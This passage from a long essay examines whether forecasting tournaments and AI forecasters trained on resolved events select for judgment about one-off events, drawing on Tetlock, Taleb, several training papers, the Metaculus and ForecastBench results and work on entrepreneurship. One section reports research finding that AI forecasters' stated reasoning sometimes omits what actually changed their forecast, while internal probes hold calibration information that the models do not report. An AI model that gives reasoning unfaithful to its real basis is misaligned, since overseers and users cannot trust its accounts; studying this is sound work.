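| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Scores get worse over longer horizons partly because more countries change over 25 years than over 5, which raises the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition. Comparing forecasts with the base rate is more informative. Over 25 years, specialists on nuclear weapons had half the error of the base rate, while forecasts about borders were only slightly better than the base rate.

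The difference is clearer in a measure of discrimination alone, which is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case that changed than to one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports that the scores of specialists on nuclear weapons fell only from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25. Other people's scores on the same questions fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, where specialists had no advantage, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

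They borrow an explanation from the political scientist Daniel Treisman, that the spread of nuclear weapons has more regular causes than border changes do. A state needs certain technology and a reason to want the bomb, and outside pressure must fail to stop it. A specialist can check each of these for any country. Borders change for many different reasons, so knowing about secession in Canada may help little with forecasting it in Sudan.

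These results depend on about 15 specialists and only three countries that became declared nuclear powers: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Respondents spent roughly a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance. The study suggests that a long time horizon does not by itself make forecasts inaccurate when the causes stay the same, but it does not test forecasts of events whose causes are new.

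One question from 1997 came closer to that. Forecasters estimated the chance that anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which nobody had done since 1945. On average, specialists gave this a 5% chance within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the others said 13% and 18%. It did not happen, so the specialists got better scores. But if someone had used one before 2007, the same forecasts would have given the specialists an average Brier score of 0.85 for the two periods, worse than the others' 0.73.

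Tetlock and colleagues conclude that an unexpected catastrophe will discredit the top forecasters whenever they had thought it less likely than everyone else did. This follows from arithmetic, so more data could not overturn it.

### Taleb's objection

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, thinks tournaments measure the wrong thing, and Tetlock partly agrees. *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013) distinguishes bets that pay a fixed amount on a yes or a no from situations in which the gain or loss depends on the size of the event. Most real decisions are of the second kind, which is much more sensitive to rare, extreme events. Taleb goes further in *On the statistical differences between binary forecasts and real-world payoffs* (2020), arguing that a good record on yes-or-no questions need not lead to good results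 in practice and can even be a bad sign under some conditions.

Suppose an insurer can earn $1 a month by covering a disaster that would cost it $200. The true chance of the disaster is 1% a month, so payouts would average $2 a month and the insurer should refuse to sell the policy. Dan gives the disaster a 0% chance every month and recommends selling. Eve gives it a 1% chance and recommends refusing.

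Dan's expected Brier score is 0.0100 and Eve's is 0.0099. There is a 55% chance that five years will pass without a disaster. In that case Dan will have a perfect score and $60 in premiums, while Eve will have a slightly worse score and no money. Telling them apart reliably would take about 1,584 months, or 132 years, by the formula from the theory of scoring.

Dan at least has the probability wrong. When the size of the harm varies, a forecaster can get the probability exactly right and still miss what matters. The problem is worst when harms are fat-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases account for much of the total. Suppose that the chance of a war killing more than x people falls in proportion to 1/x^α, where α is a constant above 1. Among wars that kill more than a million people, the average death toll is then

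α/(α − 1) million.

This is 2 million if α is 2, but 11 million if α is 1.1. Two forecasters could give the same correct probability that a war will kill more than a million people, and get the same score, while their estimates of the expected deaths differ more than fivefold.

Taleb also argues that much of the evidence that people overestimate rare dangers is spurious, because psychologists have mistaken a fear of large losses for an error about probability. Someone who worries more than the odds alone justify may be acting sensibly if the worst case is bad enough. In a tournament, though, that person would lose points for reporting a probability that reflects the worry.

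### The reply and the concessions

In 2022 Taleb and several co-authors called superforecasting research a "masquerade" that claimed to assess extreme risks through contests. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied that the research had never had that purpose. IARPA wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and the project produced them. Tetlock and his colleagues compared the criticism to dismissing a treatment that improves eyesight by 30% because patients still can't see predators miles away.

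Tetlock, Lu and Mellers also argue that nobody can do without probabilities. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the world. If any imaginable catastrophe justified a ban, anyone with a frightening story could veto any technology. Taleb and his co-authors accept that some claims of risk are frivolous, and they limit their precautions to fat-tailed processes that threaten whole systems. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply that someone still has to judge which stories are plausible enough to act on, which means judging probability even if no one writes down a number.

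They argue that forecasters should supply the probabilities and policymakers should decide how many false alarms to accept. They illustrate the tradeoff with hypothetical figures based loosely on the project's results. If policymakers want a warning before half of the events that happen, superforecasters will also give false alarms for 16% of those that don't, compared with 31% for regular forecasters. If policymakers want a warning before 99% of the events, the false alarm rates rise to 90% and 96%. The superforecasters' advantage therefore shrinks when missing an event is intolerable, the situation that most concerns Taleb.

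In his paper with Tetlock, Taleb also concedes that yes-or-no predictions are largely immune to the problems that extreme events cause elsewhere. In *The Black Swan*, he had praised Tetlock's earlier tournaments, which used the same kind of score, for showing how badly experts were calibrated. If Brier scores are evidence that experts are bad at forecasting politics, it is hard to deny that they can also show other people are good at it.

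In the 2022 reply, Tetlock's side concedes that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of selection and training to shrink towards zero as events become rarer. It also recommends the logarithmic score for extreme risks. If an event happens, the Brier score hardly distinguishes a forecast of 2.3%, which gets 0.95, from a forecast of one in a million, which gets almost exactly 1. Their logarithmic scores are 3.8 and 13.8. The logarithmic score would penalize forecasters who recklessly dismissed a catastrophe, but only after it had happened.

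Tetlock, Lu and Mellers acknowledge that nobody had tested whether the project's methods could produce teams able to cope with extreme risks. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament began a few months later, but its estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 will take most of a century to resolve.

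## AI forecasters trained and tested on one-off events

Tournament forecasters often wait months to learn an outcome, but developers can test a language model without waiting by asking it about events that happened after the cutoff date of its training data. Because they already know the outcomes, they can give the model thousands of one-off events and score every forecast at once.

### How the training works

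Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, describe one version of the method. They work at Lightning Rod Labs, which makes tools for generating this kind of training data. They started from Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and repeated these steps:

1. The researchers choose a cut-off date and collect news articles published before it. Using only those articles, a program writes a yes-or-no question about an event that should be settled within days or weeks.
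2. The model receives the question and background articles, but nothing published after the cut-off.
3. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability. It does this four times, and the four forecasts usually differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random.
4. A separate AI model reads later news and records whether the event happened. Each forecast then earns a logarithmic score, which is ln p if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it did not, where p is the stated probability. Higher scores are better.
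5. The training algorithm subtracts the average of the four scores from each score. It then adjusts the model to make the reasoning behind above-average forecasts more likely and the reasoning behind below-average ones less likely.

The algorithm is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, and developers also use it to train models on mathematics and programming.

Suppose the four forecasts are 50%, 60%, 70% and 90%. The table shows each score minus the average. A positive difference makes that forecast more likely next time.

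| Forecast | If the event happens | If it does not | Average if seven in ten such events happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.28 | +0.59 | −0.02 |
| 60% | −0.09 | +0.36 | +0.04 |
| 70% | +0.06 | +0.08 | +0.06 |
| 90% | +0.31 | −1.02 | −0.09 |

If the event happens, the model's forecast moves towards 90%, and if it doesn't, towards 50%. The honest forecast of 70% scores best only over many events.

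The method therefore selects habits of reasoning through many different one-off trials. Turtel and colleagues trained their model on 5,120 questions, using each question once, in 160 updates of 32 questions. Because the model never practised on the same event twice, a habit could grow stronger only by helping on many unrelated events.

The model learns more from each outcome than a person does. A volunteer who said 70% sees only how that forecast scored, while the algorithm compares the scores of four forecasts made from the same evidence. This may explain why outcomes alone improved the model, while a year of outcomes did little to improve the project's untrained volunteers.

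### What the model learned

Turtel and colleagues tested the model on events after 1 February 2025. They used 500 new questions from the same program and 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

| | Brier score, program's questions | Calibration error | Brier score, Metaculus questions | Calibration error |
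|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.243 | 0.173 | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Before training, median of seven forecasts | 0.248 | 0.186 | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| After training | 0.198 | 0.060 | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| Untrained model seven times larger | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.211 | 0.191 |

On the Metaculus questions, the model's Brier score improved by 27% and its calibration error fell by half. Its Brier score improved by 19% on the program's own questions, which were more like those it was trained on. Turtel and colleagues suggest that the gain was larger on Metaculus because Metaculus questions cover better-known events, for which the articles contain more useful information.

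The 27% improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because the untrained model did hardly better than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. If 23% of the Metaculus questions resolved yes, always answering 23% would have matched the trained model's 0.179.

Better calibration probably accounts for just over half of the improvement. Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score uses the square of the calibration error. If the error were similar across all probabilities, an average error of 0.218 would add about 0.047 to the score, and an average error of 0.104 would add about 0.011. The difference is 0.036, out of a total improvement of 0.068. Most of the rest would come from better discrimination.

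### Open-ended questions and calibration elsewhere

A model can easily get a yes-or-no question right for the wrong reason. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a smaller Qwen3 model, OpenForecaster, on questions with many possible answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model gives a name and the probability q that the name is right. It scores 1 − (1 − q)² if the name is right and −q² if it is wrong.

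If a model's answer has probability p of being right and the model states probability q, the expected score is 2pq − q². This is highest when q equals p, so the rule is proper, and the best expected score is p². On hard questions, however, finding a better answer raises this score very little. Increasing the chance of being right from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075. Chandak and colleagues found that training on this score alone reduced exploration on hard questions, so they combined it with a reward for a correct answer. If the two are added, with 1 point for a correct answer, the same improvement raises the expected total by 0.0575, and that total is still highest when q equals p.

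The 52,183 training questions came from about 248,000 articles in five news outlets, published up to April 2025. The main test used questions from different outlets about events from May to August 2025, so that the model could not succeed by learning the habits of particular newspapers. The model matched much larger commercial models on accuracy and calibration, and its long-term predictions became more consistent with one another.

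The model's calibration also improved on several popular benchmarks outside forecasting. Human calibration training has rarely carried over so well. But the model may have learned only to state less confidence, as the Canadian analysts did. If it was overconfident on all of the benchmarks before training, stating less confidence would be enough to improve its calibration on them. A benchmark on which it was underconfident before training would test this explanation.

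### Learning to search

In both of these projects, the researchers chose what the model read. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let the model look for its own evidence. For each question, the model had up to ten turns to read pages, retrieve economic data and make at most three web searches, all restricted to information from before the cut-off. The reward was 1 minus the Brier score.

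The 2,113 training questions and 265 test questions all came from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The researchers selected questions whose market price, which serves as the crowd's probability, was between 10% and 90% at the cut-off. After one pass through the training questions, calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. The model also gave an answer almost every time, up from 79%, and tried 2.25 searches per question, down from 3.8.

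Afifi and colleagues compared their model with four larger commercial models on 265 questions. All five scored worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%, while the market price scored 0.189. Afifi and colleagues emphasise that their model finished first, but it scored 0.254 against 0.256 for the next best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and a difference that small could easily be luck. The training made the model more careful, but the test gives little sign that it could tell which events would happen.

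Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, got clearer gains by asking about each event on several dates, as IARPA's scoring did for people. They turned 1,028 Polymarket events into 3,965 forecasting tasks and trained GLM-4.5-Air, another openly available Chinese model. Its Brier score on later events from the same collection fell from 0.731 to 0.626, while spreading the probability evenly over the answers scored 0.771. On FutureX, a separate forecasting benchmark, the model's score fell from 0.612 to 0.528. They also swapped evidence between the original and trained models and found that training had made the model better at both finding evidence and using it.

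The next table shows how far each project's test questions differed from its training questions.

| Project | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | Yes-or-no questions that a program wrote from news | Later questions from the same program; questions people wrote for Metaculus |
| Chandak and colleagues | Open-ended questions from five news outlets | Later questions from other outlets; FutureX; benchmarks outside forecasting |
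| Afifi and colleagues | Polymarket questions | Later Polymarket questions |
| Ye and colleagues | Polymarket questions, each asked on several dates | Later questions from the same collection; FutureX |

The events are always new, but the kind of question usually changes little. The tests outside forecasting differ most from the training questions, and they provide evidence about calibration. None of the projects separately tested new kinds of events.

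### Leaked outcomes

Training on past events works only if the model has no access to the outcome when it makes its forecast. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that the evidence may contain information from after the cut-off, or that the outcome may have been in the model's original training data.

Search engines often leak answers, because websites update old articles and later events affect the ranking of results. Chandak and colleagues instead used fixed monthly copies of the news and gave the model only articles from at least a month before the answer was due. Questions can also leak answers. A program that writes a question from an article reporting the answer tends to include hints, and more than 40% of the selected questions contained them even though the instructions forbade it. Training on questions with the hints left in made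 the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned to use clues in the wording.

It is harder to check what a model remembers. Turtel and colleagues write that all their training events came after Qwen3's knowledge cutoff, and their tests begin in February 2025. But Chandak and colleagues point out that Alibaba has published no cutoff for Qwen3, which it released in April 2025. The model's own answers about the date are inconsistent, most often October 2023 or June 2024. Its original training data could therefore include some of the outcomes in those tests. Before the forecasting training, the model scored close to 0.25, so it evidently did not recall many of them, though the training could have taught it to make better use of what it did recall.

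Leaks have also cast doubt on earlier claims that AI had caught up with people. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reviews one system that scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). The system may have seen later information in misdated articles. Its lead also depended on a statistical correction to its probabilities that nobody applied to the crowd's. Without the correction, it scored 0.0999.

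### Rewards that damage calibration

Much of the recent progress in AI reasoning comes from rewarding models only for correct answers. This works well in mathematics, but it gives a forecaster no reason to report its uncertainty accurately, because a model that is 55% sure of an answer gets the same reward whether it reports 55% or 100%. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) explain in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that such a reward treats a confident error like a cautious guess, so calibration can get worse even as accuracy improves. Chandak and colleagues saw this happen when they rewarded only accuracy.

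Even a proper scoring rule can lose its effect inside the training algorithm. The usual form of GRPO includes a further step. After subtracting the average, it divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Ye and colleagues prove that this can change which forecast the training favours. Let q(k) be the probability of outcome k given the evidence, and σ(k) the standard deviation of the scores of the model's forecasts when k happens. With large groups of forecasts, training then pushes the model towards probabilities proportional to

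q(k)/σ(k).

Suppose the right forecast for a yes-or-no question scored by the Brier rule is 70%, and the model's forecasts cluster closely around it. The slope of the squared error is 0.6 if the event happens and 1.4 if it does not, so the scores vary less when the event happens. Dividing each outcome's probability by its slope gives yes a weight of 0.7/0.6, or 1.17, and no a weight of 0.3/1.4, or 0.21. Yes then has 84% of the total weight, so training moves the forecasts from 70% towards 84%. At 84%, the same calculation gives 93%, and the forecasts keep drifting towards certainty. The logarithmic rule produces the same drift.

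When a question has more than two possible answers, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or shift probability between answers. In experiments, Ye and colleagues found that the division worsened the Brier score but hardly changed how often the model's top-ranked answer was right. A developer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem. The remedy is to leave the division out, as Turtel, Chandak, Ye and their colleagues all did.

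### Reasoning fitted to the outcome

The algorithm strengthens every word of reasoning that led to an above-average forecast, even if the argument was bad. Afifi and colleagues give an example from their tests. The question was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026, and the cut-off was 11 June. The filter against leaks blocked two pages that the model tried to open, leaving it with Trump's withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in his first term and an August 2024 article about the coming US election. The model had found almost nothing about US relations with Iran in 2026, but it answered 20%. The question resolved as no, so the forecast received an excellent Brier score of 0.04.

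An earlier method by Halawi and colleagues had the same weakness more directly. They had a model write several arguments for each question, used the outcome to pick those that scored well, and trained the model to imitate them. An irrelevant argument that does no harm on average can persist indefinitely under this training, even though enough varied questions should leave only sound habits, since bad arguments should score badly as often as they score well.

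Sarfati and colleagues tested whether the written reasoning of trained AI forecasters reflects what determines their forecasts. They removed an influential article from the evidence and asked for the forecast again. In 23% of the cases where this mattered most, the forecast changed but the reasoning did not. When they inserted a made-up article instead, the reasoning failed to disclose the article's influence only 2.9% of the time. They also made a forecaster answer before it had written any reasoning, and this recovered most of its eventual answers and confidence. Reasoning improved accuracy only slightly.

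Sarfati and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to estimate whether the model's forecast was right. The probes were much better calibrated than the model's stated probabilities. So the model's internal activity contained information about its reliability that the model had not been trained to report.

For ordinary questions, an AI forecaster's reasoning may not matter if its track record is good enough. The reasoning matters more for an unfamiliar event, where a user would want to know whether the forecast depends on something that is still true, though the reasoning a forecaster states only partly shows this.

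### Live tournaments

Live tournaments avoid leaks because everyone forecasts before the outcome exists. Metaculus has repeatedly compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. It chooses the bots by their results on questions the professionals do not answer, so a bot cannot get onto the team through luck on the questions used in the comparison. It also hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

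The table shows the bots' average lead over the professionals per question. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the figures up to spring 2026, and Wilson gives the latest one. On Metaculus' logarithmic scale, a deficit of 20 points means roughly that the professionals gave the actual outcome 61% when the bots gave it 50%.

| Round | Bots' lead over professionals | 95% confidence interval |
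|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The last interval is an estimate from Wilson's p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about three points, so either team could be several points better than the other despite the summer result. But between mid-2025 and spring 2026 the bots clearly closed most of the gap, after a year with no visible trend.

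Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. In the spring, the professional team did better than the bots on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots tended to have larger margins on the questions where they did better. The bots were ahead on questions with numerical answers, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and behind on the others, although there were too few questions of each type to be sure.

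Metaculus instructed its own bots to work out what would happen if nothing changed, and told them that good forecasters give this outcome extra weight because the world usually changes slowly. Some of the bots' skill therefore came from a superforecaster habit that Metaculus had written into their instructions.

Results in the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter, are similar. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in one of the 2026 contests and a system from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. Each contest has only about fifty questions, so the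 order at the top depends heavily on luck, but luck alone is unlikely to have put so many AI systems there.

### Parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, is much larger, with 500 questions in each round. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts, and half are market questions from forecasting websites such as Metaculus and Polymarket. In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had likely matched the accuracy of superforecasters. If the best system, from the company Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were 14% to 16%.

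AI had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary list by July. The institute gives more weight to market questions because they often call for judgment about novel, one-off events. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

These results show how good AI forecasters have become, but they don't show that training on outcomes is the reason. Cassi's system breaks a question into parts, searches for news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. The bot that won Metaculus's spring tournament also used commercial models, with extensive automated research. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) puts the general-purpose models ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialised systems. If the developers of ChatGPT and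 Claude did not train them on forecasting questions, most of the skill must have carried over from other work, which would be stronger evidence of transfer than any experiment on people has provided. But companies rarely publish enough about their training to show whether they used such questions.

### The human baseline

The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares systems that keep improving with two-year-old forecasts from people who worked mostly alone and hardly updated them. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here, but the results of the Good Judgment Project's elite teams support its point about working alone.

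The comparison is also indirect, because the AI systems answered later questions than the superforecasters did. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, finds that the superforecasters' result rests on 57 resolved market questions, while some AI entries have answered more than 3,000. To adjust for difficulty, ForecastBench subtracts the market price's Brier score on each question from the forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100, so their adjusted score is −0.017, with negative scores meaning better than the market.

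ForecastBench then converts the adjusted scores to an index on which higher is better, and the index can mislead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, reported that superforecasters led the best AI entry on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August they trailed by 75.6 to 76.6, although their forecasts had not changed. Their index score fell because the newer questions were harder for the markets, which shifted the whole scale. In adjusted Brier scores, the best AI entry improved from about 0.002 worse than the market to 0.022 better, while superforecasters stayed 0.017 better.

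The institute warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. No results from that round seem to have appeared by early December. The Metaculus rounds are much smaller, but they are the better evidence because they use fresh human forecasts on the same questions.

### What the market price contributes

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the current market price. That price already combines the judgment of many people, so a system can do well by repeating it. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions.

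Dominus measured how much forecasters improved on the market price. Of the 527 entries he tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market. With so many tests, a few entries will look better by luck, and after correcting for this, no entry demonstrably beat the market. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Each did significantly better than the market when tested alone, and Dominus argues that they deserve separate tests because others had singled them out before his analysis. But roughly 90 entries might be as good as the market, and chance alone would put about two of them that far ahead.

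His scoring was somewhat harsh because it used the price on the day the forecasts were due, while forecasters had seen the price from ten days earlier. Copying that older price would score 70.9 on the index. The superforecasters and Cassi's system scored about five points higher. The models that ForecastBench runs itself scored 51.5 without the price, barely above the 50 for always saying 50%. With the price, they scored 68.1, which is lower than if they had simply copied it.

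Afifi and colleagues found much the same on Polymarket. With the price available, every model scored between 0.186 and 0.215, and none reliably beat the crowd's 0.189. Hiding the price worsened the scores by 0.04 to 0.075, several times the effect of training the models. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, a preprint by a little-known forecasting group, Vaticinus Research (2026), finds that over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, leading models contributed almost nothing beyond the price and larger models were no better, while superforecasters contributed far more. However, only one round included human forecasters, and the preprint appeared before Cassi's system passed them.

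The superforecasters also saw the market price, and one of them wrote that 36% seemed about right. Using the price is sensible, and a customer who wants an accurate forecast doesn't need to care where the accuracy comes from. The price matters more if a high score is meant to show general skill at judging one-off events. A plan that nobody else knows about has no market price, and evidence from Dominus and Afifi suggests that many models that look competent with a price are close to guessing without one.

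This objection applies less to the Metaculus tournaments, where the bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts, although a bot that searches the web may still find a market on a similar question. The bots nearly matched the professionals there, which suggests that the best systems can do more than copy existing forecasts.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. An AI system did about as well as the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market data. Superforecasters did better on the September 2025 decision, when they put the probability of a cut at 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s. But a single outcome is weak evidence of who had better judgment.

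Many market questions are also less novel than the institute's description suggests. Good Judgment quotes two of its examples: whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Both events happen once, but sports statistics and temperature records give a forecaster a good starting point.

Alexander thinks the open problem is how quickly AI's success declines on other kinds of question, such as conditional ones like how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. People choosing between plans need such answers, but they are hard to score. If the Democrats win, nobody will see what the market would have done had they lost, so neither a tournament nor a training algorithm can check the comparison directly.

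## The difference between judging an event and carrying out an act

To choose between plans, people need forecasts of how each would turn out. But somebody has to think of the plans first, and somebody has to carry out the chosen one. Step four of the inference is that many different one-shot trials can select for competence at one-shot acts. This is a stronger claim than saying they can select for good judgment.

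### What an act needs besides a forecast

A tournament question comes with its possible answers already written. The Joint Chiefs of Staff could give the Bay of Pigs landing a 30% chance of success because other people had already planned it. Good forecasts help a president reject a bad plan, but if every proposed plan is bad, someone has to invent a better one.

A plan also has many steps. A forecaster only has to estimate the chance that all the steps will work, but the people who carry out the plan have to complete each one, notice when something has gone wrong and find a way around it. Forecasters do something similar when they update on the news, but if they react late, they only lose a few points, and the delay doesn't affect the event.

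Opponents add a further difficulty because they respond to the act. Suppose a force can land on either of two beaches, and the defenders can guard only one. A landing on the guarded beach always fails. An unopposed landing succeeds 80% of the time in the north and 60% in the south. Someone asked about an unopposed landing in the north would correctly say 80%. But if the defenders work out that the north is the better beach, they will guard it, and a landing there will fail. The attackers do best to choose at random, landing in the north with probability 3/7. Their chance of success is then about 34% whichever beach is guarded (4/7 × 60% if it is the north, 3/7 × 80% if it is the south).

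Randomising also protects Foster and Vohra's forecaster against a hostile opponent, but only over a long sequence of forecasts. The attackers land only once, and even with the best possible strategy they have about a two-in-three chance of failing.

### A plan with ten steps

Suppose a plan has ten independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and fails if any step fails. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A forecaster who says 60% has judged the plan correctly, but it still fails four times in ten. Her expected Brier score is 0.24, so a tournament would hardly distinguish her from someone who always says 50% and scores 0.25.

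Raising the 60% requires improving the plan or carrying it out better. For a 90% chance overall, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time. Recovering from failures can help even more, and a one-shot act may leave room to repair some steps even though the whole act can't be attempted again. If the people carrying out the plan can retry each failed step once, with the same 95% chance of success, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole plan 97.5%. If they can repair only half of the failures, the plan succeeds 78% of the time.

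Good judgment can help indirectly by identifying the weak step in a plan. If nine steps each have a 98% chance of success and a tenth has a 70% chance, the plan succeeds 58% of the time. Raising the weak step to 95% would bring the total to 79%. Finding that step takes the ability to discriminate between steps, because an accurate forecast for the whole plan does not show which one is weak. Somebody also has to know how to fix it.

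The steps of a real plan are rarely independent. In the extreme case, all ten succeed or fail together, depending on one hidden factor, such as whether the planners are mistaken about the enemy. The plan then works 95% of the time rather than 60%, but retries no longer help, because the second attempt runs into the same problem.

### When it pays to act

Now suppose that an act gains 1 if it succeeds and costs 9 if it fails. If the chance of success is p, the average result is

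p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9,

which is positive only if p is above 90%. An agent that believes its chance is 95% expects to gain 0.5. If the true chance is 75%, it will lose 1.5 on average. An agent that correctly believed 75% would do nothing and lose nothing.

Calibration is therefore worth 1.5 to this agent, all of it in avoided losses. It helps the agent decide when to act, but it doesn't make the act more likely to succeed. The agent would gain from this act only if its true chance of success were above 90%.

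An agent with several opportunities can also gain from discrimination. Suppose half of its opportunities have a 95% chance of success and half have 55%. An agent that always quotes the base rate, as Ana does, says 75% every time. It is perfectly calibrated and never acts. An agent that can tell the opportunities apart acts only on the better half and gains 0.25 per opportunity on average. It gains by choosing which plans to carry out, since it carries them out no better than Ana would. This skill is worth less to an agent with a single opportunity, which can only take it or decline it.

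Inventing many plans makes it harder to judge the chosen one. Suppose an agent thinks of ten plans that all have a true chance of 75%, and its estimates have independent errors of about 10 percentage points, as often too low as too high. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 90%. About half the time it will be above the threshold, and the agent will then act on a plan that loses 1.5 on average. Its errors balance out over the ten plans, but the plan that looks best tends to be the one it has overestimated most. A short tournament with many contestants tends to pick a lucky winner for the same reason. The agent could learn how much to discount its favourite plan from how earlier favourites turned out, but only if it has carried out enough similar plans.

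A supervisor who wants to know whether the agent's chance of success is above 90% needs a similar record. An agent with a 90% success rate will succeed 29 times in a row a little less than 5% of the time, so 29 comparable trials without a failure are reasonable evidence that the rate is higher. If there is one failure, similar evidence requires 46 trials. Nobody can run 29 comparable trials of an act that no one has performed, so the record has to come from other acts.

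### Founders who start another company

Some people start several companies, so we can check whether success at one difficult venture predicts success at the next. *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital* (Lerner and co-authors, 2010) covers founders backed by venture capital firms, which invest in young companies. It counts a venture as a success if the company went public, meaning it listed its shares on a stock exchange. Other things being equal, first-time founders had an 18% chance of success, compared with 20% for founders who had failed before and 30% for those who had succeeded before.

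The founders who had failed did only slightly better than first-time founders, so experience alone seems to have added little, as it did for untrained forecasters. It may have added even less than the figures suggest, because investors probably backed the more promising of those who had failed.

Founders who had succeeded before were ten percentage points more likely to succeed with their next company than founders who had failed. Even if lasting ability explained this whole difference, the results of one company and the next would correlate at only about 0.1. By the formula for reliability, a founder would then need a record of nine companies to reach a reliability of 0.5. The consistency of the Good Judgment Project's forecasters implies a correlation of only about 0.05 between two tournament questions, so one company provides about as much evidence of ability as two questions. But forecasters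 typically answered about 60 questions a year, and few people found nine companies in a lifetime.

The ten points may also come from something other than ability. *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010), the study that Lerner summarises, found that successful founders consistently chose the right industry and the right time to enter it. Those who had timed one market well were also more likely to outperform industry peers with their next venture. The study suggests that suppliers and customers commit more to founders they believe to be skilled, making further success more likely. If so, a founder whose first success was mostly luck would get the same help.

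*Skill vs. Luck in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*, an earlier paper by the same team (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues), found that backing from more experienced venture capital firms improved the chance of success, but only for founders who had not succeeded before. One explanation is that proven founders already know what an experienced investor could teach them. Another is that their reputation already attracts the staff and customers that a well-known investor would bring. The finding makes it less likely that proven founders succeed only because they get better investors, but it does not rule out other advantages of a good reputation.

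Choosing when to enter a market is the part of a founder's work that most resembles forecasting. Some of what carries over from one company to the next may therefore be judgment about when to act rather than skill at running a company. The figures include no forecasts by the founders, so they cannot show whether people with good Brier scores make good founders. To find out, researchers would have to score people's forecasts, then compare how their ventures turned out when each had similar money and staff. Even then, a company would be an imperfect example of a one-shot act, because founders can change the product, replace managers and raise more money along the way.

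### Games without instructions

AI systems can attempt far more first-time tasks than any founder can. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of 135 small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to differ from existing games and from one another. A player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The AI is told that it is playing a game and should try to win, but not what counts as winning or what the controls do. It has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then carry out a plan, so the games test much of what tournament questions leave out.

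Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. If a player completes a level, the score is

(human actions ÷ player's actions)²,

with a small bonus for beating the human figure. Taking twice as many actions as the human therefore earns 25%. The human figure is roughly the median among people who completed the level on their first try at the game. ARC Prize describes the games as fully solvable by people, but this means that at least two of about ten testers finished each one, so a typical person would not finish them all.

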